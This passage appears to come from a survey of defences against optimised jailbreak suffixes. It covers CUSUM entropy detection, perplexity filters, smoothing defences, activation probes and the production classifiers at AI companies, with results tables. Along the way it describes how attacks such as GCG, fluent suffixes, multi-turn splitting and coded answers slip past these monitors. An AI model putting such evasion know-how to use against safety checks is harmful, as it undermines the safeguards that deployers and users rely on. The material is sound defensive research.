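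The numbers are next-token entropies, which measure how uncertain the model's predictions are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from. A fluent suffix could therefore have ordinary perplexity but unusually high entropy for many tokens in a row.

The detector first needs a baseline. Chat services usually put the developer's fixed instructions, the system prompt, before the user's message. CPD takes the entropy $H_i^{\text{sys}}$ at each token of the system prompt and computes a typical value and a typical spread:

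$$\hat\mu_0=\operatorname{median}(H_i^{\text{sys}}),\qquad \hat\sigma_0=1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}\big(|H_i^{\text{sys}}-\hat\mu_0|\big)$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the spread equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The median is 2.0. The distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0, with a median of 0.5, so the spread is 0.74. The advantage of using medians is that the high value of 4.0 hardly affects either figure.

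CPD then standardises the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

With this baseline, an entropy of 3.1 gives a standardised value of about 1.5. The detector adds these values up, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t=\max\{0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k\},\qquad W_0=0$$

The statistician E. S. Page introduced this procedure, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. The constant $k$, called the slack, is zero in the main tests. CPD raises an alarm at the first token where the sum reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began just after the sum was last at zero.

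In the following example, the threshold is 5 and the suffix really begins at token 5:

| Token | Standardised entropy | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at token 8. No single value is remarkable, but four high ones in a row push the sum over the threshold. The sum was last at zero at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3, two tokens too early. The estimate is early because the sum rose slightly at token 3, for reasons unrelated to the suffix, and the dip at token 4 was too small to bring it back to zero.

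The slack controls how easily the sum returns to zero. With a slack of 0.5, the same values would keep the sum at zero through token 4, so the estimated onset would correctly be token 5. But the sum would reach only 3.3 by token 8, too low to trigger the alarm. With a slack of −0.5, the alarm would come at token 6, but the sum would never return to zero, so the estimated onset would be token 1.

### Results on perplexity-matched prompts

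Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD on six open chat models, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. The attacks are harmful requests with suffixes from five search methods. 200 attacks use GCG, and the rest use AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA, most of which aim for fluent text. Half of the harmless prompts come from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions.

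The researchers chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three of the fluent methods. Using the perplexity of the whole prompt to detect attacks was therefore no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. This result follows from the benchmark's design, so it does not show how well a perplexity filter would work on ordinary traffic.

Windowed perplexity and CPD can still do better than guessing, because they depend on how the unusual tokens are spread through the prompt. The table compares CPD with windowed perplexity at the best of five window lengths for each model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

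| Model | F1, best window | F1, CPD | AUROC, best window | AUROC, CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD has the higher F1 on five models and ties on Vicuna-7B. Half of the prompts are attacks, so the baseline for these scores is 0.67, the F1 of a detector that flags everything. CPD's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five test splits, so its smaller leads could be due to chance.

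About 80% of CPD's alarms on Llama-2-7B came inside a suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windows. None came in the request before the suffix. These figures are based on where the alarm went off, not on the estimated onset, which can be too early, as in the example.

The other 20% or so were false alarms on harmless prompts. Together with the F1 score, this implies that CPD flagged roughly one harmless prompt in five. A filter that rejected that many legitimate requests would be unusable, though the rate might be lower on ordinary traffic because the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult.

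### The sum matters more than the entropy

An ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, shows where the improvement comes from. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried both entropy and NLL on Llama-2-7B, with and without the cumulative sum. These are the F1 scores:

| | NLL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The cumulative sum improved both signals by 12 to 14 points, but entropy did worse than NLL in both rows. Perplexity filters already use NLL, so the strongest detector in the study is a perplexity detector with a cumulative sum, rather than the entropy detector in the study's title. The researchers kept entropy for their other tests because the system prompt provides a baseline for it, which they say NLL lacks. They report the comparison between entropy and NLL for only one of the six models, so NLL may not be better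 on the others.

A cumulative sum has its own weakness because it can grow with the length of the prompt. If harmless text has an average standardised entropy of just 0.1, the sum rises by about 5 over 50 tokens. The researchers matched the two groups of prompts by perplexity, not length, so if the attacks tended to be longer, part of CPD's lead could come from their length. This would be consistent with a slack of −0.5 giving the highest F1 on all six models, since that setting adds half a point for every token even when the entropy stays at the baseline.

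CPD's lead also depends on having examples of the attack. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, CPD's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the best windows' 0.47 to 0.51. These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because each test contained far more harmless prompts than attacks.

Cumulative sums can also fail across whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues applied one to harmfulness scores for each turn. When an attack spread its goal over four turns, the sum raised an alarm in only about 12% of the successful jailbreaks, because each turn looked harmless by itself and added little to the total.

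### Deciding when to call a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still help decide which prompts go to a guard model, a second language model that judges whether a prompt is safe. Meta's Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' tests, while CPD adds almost no computation to what the chat model already does. They therefore sent only prompts with a high enough CPD score to the guard.

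They tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks:

| | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, guard checks every prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| F1, with the gate at its highest savings | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Guard calls saved, threshold with the best F1 | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Guard calls saved, highest savings at the same rounded F1 | 42.2% | 33.8% |
| Guard calls saved, best windowed gate | 18.2% | 13.5% |

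At the highest savings, recall with the first guard fell from 85% to 82%, so about 20 more of the 724 attacks got through. F1 stayed stable because the gate also kept some harmless prompts away from the guard, which would have flagged them by mistake.

A more serious problem is that every attack in this test had an optimised suffix. CPD relies on the observation that users' requests, harmful or not, have entropies similar to those of the system prompt. By that logic, a harmful request in plain English would not raise the sum much. The gate would often not send it to the guard, so part of the money a service saved would come from leaving the simplest harmful requests unchecked.

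Some of the suffixes were designed to deceive Llama Guard as well as the chat model, but none were designed to deceive CPD. The researchers warn that attackers may look for suffixes that cause little change in entropy. Adapted attacks got past perplexity filters and remained mostly effective, so CPD's scores probably overstate its value against an informed attacker. CPD also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. And it covers only suffixes, not optimised text before the request or inside a document that the model retrieves.

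### Topical match

A detector could instead compare the meanings of different parts of a prompt. It might embed the first and second halves separately and flag the prompt if the two embeddings are far apart. There seems to be no published test of such a detector on optimised prompts, but the findings about loosely related words give reasons to doubt that it would work.

Whole optimised prompts would often pass a detector that looks at coherence. The prompt for the sentence about autoimmune disease, for example, contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies", which lie close together in an embedding space, and the lack of grammar between them would hardly matter. Comparing the prompt with the answer would not help either, because the related words make the two seem to belong together.

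A GCG suffix is easier to notice, since its words often have nothing to do with the request. But harmless prompts often change topic too. People paste in an error message or a page of a novel, ask for a translation of a text about something else, or ask two unrelated questions in one message. A threshold strict enough to catch unrelated suffixes would also flag many of these prompts.

Fluent suffixes remove even that advantage. In the nearest thing to a direct test, *COLD-Attack* (2024) reports that a model trained to recognise consecutive sentences accepted 88% to 98% of the attack's fluent suffixes as continuations of the request, depending on which chat model was attacked.

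### Stability under rewording

Optimised prompts usually stop working after a few random changes, while ordinary requests mostly still work. A defender can therefore make such changes to every prompt before the model answers it, which disrupts many attacks without having to identify them.

Paraphrasing, which Jain and colleagues tested alongside their perplexity filters, is the simplest version. It stopped most attacks on Vicuna but made answers to harmless instructions worse. Part of this decline may have occurred because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered the instruction instead. Jain and colleagues expect a greater decline for prompts that contain worked examples.

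The harmful request survives paraphrasing, so paraphrasing helps only if the model would refuse that request without the adversarial suffix. Alpaca-7B, which had little safety training, complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, and paraphrasing lowered the success rate of attacks on it only from 96% to 88%. The paraphraser can also be attacked. Jain and colleagues showed that an optimised prompt could make Llama-2-7B, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They had full access to the paraphraser, which a real attacker would often lack.

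They also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces at random, which leaves the text unchanged but alters the units the model processes. At the best setting, this reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Harmful requests without a suffix became slightly more successful, perhaps because the models had learned to refuse only requests split into the usual tokens. On a test of answer quality, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48%.

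Other defences alter several copies of the prompt and follow the majority of the results. SmoothLLM, for example, changes random characters in each copy. If a change stops the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance that it stops the attack in at least half of $N$ copies is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

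Voting over ten copies raises a 70% chance per copy to 95% overall, but it lowers a 10% chance per copy to about 0.2%. It therefore strengthens a good defence and weakens a poor one, and it requires the model to answer ten times.

Pratap and colleagues tested four defences of this general type on the readable jailbreaks they had used against a perplexity detector. The table shows the average success rate over six open models:

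| Defence | What it does to the prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | changes characters in ten copies | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | removes tokens from the end and checks what is left | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | rewrites seven copies | 16.0% |

None of these defences helped much on average, and some did harm. SmoothLLM raised the jailbreak success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The averages depend mostly on Phi-4 and IBM's Granite, because the other four models refused all 100 jailbreaks even without any defence.

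A readable jailbreak works through its meaning, so rewording it without changing the meaning leaves the attack intact. Filling in hidden words can even restore the attack, since a story with a third of its words missing is often easy to reconstruct. Erase-and-Check had the same average success rate whether it could remove a tenth or half of the prompt, which suggests that the harmful part was not concentrated at the end.

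Fluent suffixes may fall between these cases. The Semantic Smoothing paper reported strong results against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although the last two produce fairly readable text. An attack optimised by search against one model may depend on its exact wording even when it reads well, whereas a jailbreak that circulates publicly has already worked in many versions. If so, testing for instability would catch some attacks that perplexity misses.

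### Probes that recognise optimised prompts

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a model produces while it processes text. Because the model computes these activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. It can also pick up differences that perplexity misses, such as those between optimised and random prompts in Llama 2.

Melamed and colleagues trained probes to tell evil twins from the natural prompts they imitate. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token and looked for individual values that differed most between the two groups:

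$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}h^{\text{optimised}}_{i,j}$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th activation for prompt $i$. They kept only the values with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. These sparse probes separated the two groups with high accuracy, even with few values. The groups consist of pairs with nearly the same effect on the model, so the probes cannot have relied on differences in the output.

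Melamed and colleagues suggest that a service could use such a probe at an intermediate layer to raise an alarm before the model has finished processing the prompt. An intermediate layer is a sensible choice because, in the chat models, the predictions for a twin and its original diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few.

It is less clear what the probes recognise. In a control test, the same method was little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. If those were strings of random tokens, a probe that detects garbled text should have identified them easily. The activations that the probe uses may also be unimportant to the attack. In most layers, setting them to zero weakened optimised prompts no more than natural ones. An attacker might therefore be able to avoid those activations without weakening the prompt.

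The study covers only GCG prompts and models with up to three billion parameters, and it doesn't report how often the probes would flag unusual but harmless text such as code or Finnish. Since the natural prompts were ordinary sentences, a probe could have learned to flag any text that isn't an ordinary sentence.

### Probes that recognise harmful requests

Most activation detectors answer a different question, namely whether a prompt is harmful. HERALD, a detector that Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, presented at an ICML workshop, tracks the answer from layer to layer. For each layer $l$, the researchers found a direction $v_l$ that best separates harmful from safe prompts. They then measured how far the activation $h_l$ at the last token points that way:

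$$p_l=\Big\langle \frac{h_l}{\|h_l\|},\,\frac{v_l}{\|v_l\|}\Big\rangle$$

For harmful prompts, this value typically starts near zero and rises steadily through the layers, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarises the curve in seven numbers, including its final height, its smoothness and the layer where it first becomes high, and passes them to a classifier with 288 parameters.

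HERALD had an average F1 of 85% to 89% on eight collections of prompts, depending on the chat model. Most of this comes from the final layer. With OLMo2-7B, the last value alone gives 87.8%, compared with 89.3% for the whole curve. On a collection of jailbreaks, HERALD beat all four guard models only with OLMo2-7B, scoring 98.4% against 96.9% for the best guard. With the other three chat models it scored between 92.1% and 95.8%, below the two best guards, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it beat all four guards with every chat model.

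HERALD would ideally flag a harmful request with or without a suffix and ignore an evil twin that asks about star formation, so it does not measure coherence. HERALD reads only the last token, so text at the end of the prompt can still weaken it. Adding 200 harmless tokens to jailbreaks lowered its F1 from 86.3% to 81.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not test suffixes designed to lower HERALD's score, which they describe as an open problem. This is a concern because Ball and colleagues found that successful GCG suffixes push a model's activations away from refusal, and a suffix might similarly move them away from a harm direction. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that the activation-based and gradient-based detectors they tested missed nearly all prompts from one optimised attack.

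Probes also often do worse on new kinds of data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical phrasings. It also cites an earlier study by Fomin in which AUROC fell by 8 to 16 percentage points on collections the classifier had not been trained on.

David and Fomin tried to reduce this loss by asking the model to classify the user's message. They added a short instruction after the message, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then removed it so that it could not affect the answer. On collections of attacks that were not used to train the probe, the instruction improved AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its limit. Asking for the meaningless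 labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the meaning of the labels, except at very low false positive rates, where the meaningful labels helped.

### What AI companies use

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI all published papers in 2026 about probes for their own models. These probes look for dangerous subjects, such as weapons or hacking, not odd text.

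*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only sends exchanges to the second stage. In an earlier version, which used a small language model as the first stage, about 10% of traffic reached the second. The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it did not affect users. Anthropic's previous system had refused 0.38%.

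The Anthropic classifiers also read the answer alongside the prompt. The researchers had found attacks that split a harmful request into pieces spread through harmless text, or made the model answer in a code that only the prompt explained. Every piece of such a prompt can be coherent. Replacing the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange roughly halved the rate of serious failures, from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in 226,000. Two failures are too few for a precise comparison.

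Google's probes examine only the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their findings informed probes now used in Gemini. They faced the same problem as whole-prompt perplexity filters, since averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Their remedies are also similar. One new design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, and another averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

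Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's score alone if it is very low or very high, and otherwise runs the language model. When the language model checked about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Reflection AI's probe adds a memory of earlier tokens, much as CPD does. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which an AI agent used tools. It updates its state at every token, so it can flag harm while the model is still writing. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

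The three companies' evidence about determined attackers differs in strength. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Alfano and colleagues estimate that their probe would cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but they replayed recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the complete system for more than 1,700 hours in total. None found a single method that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as it would without safeguards.
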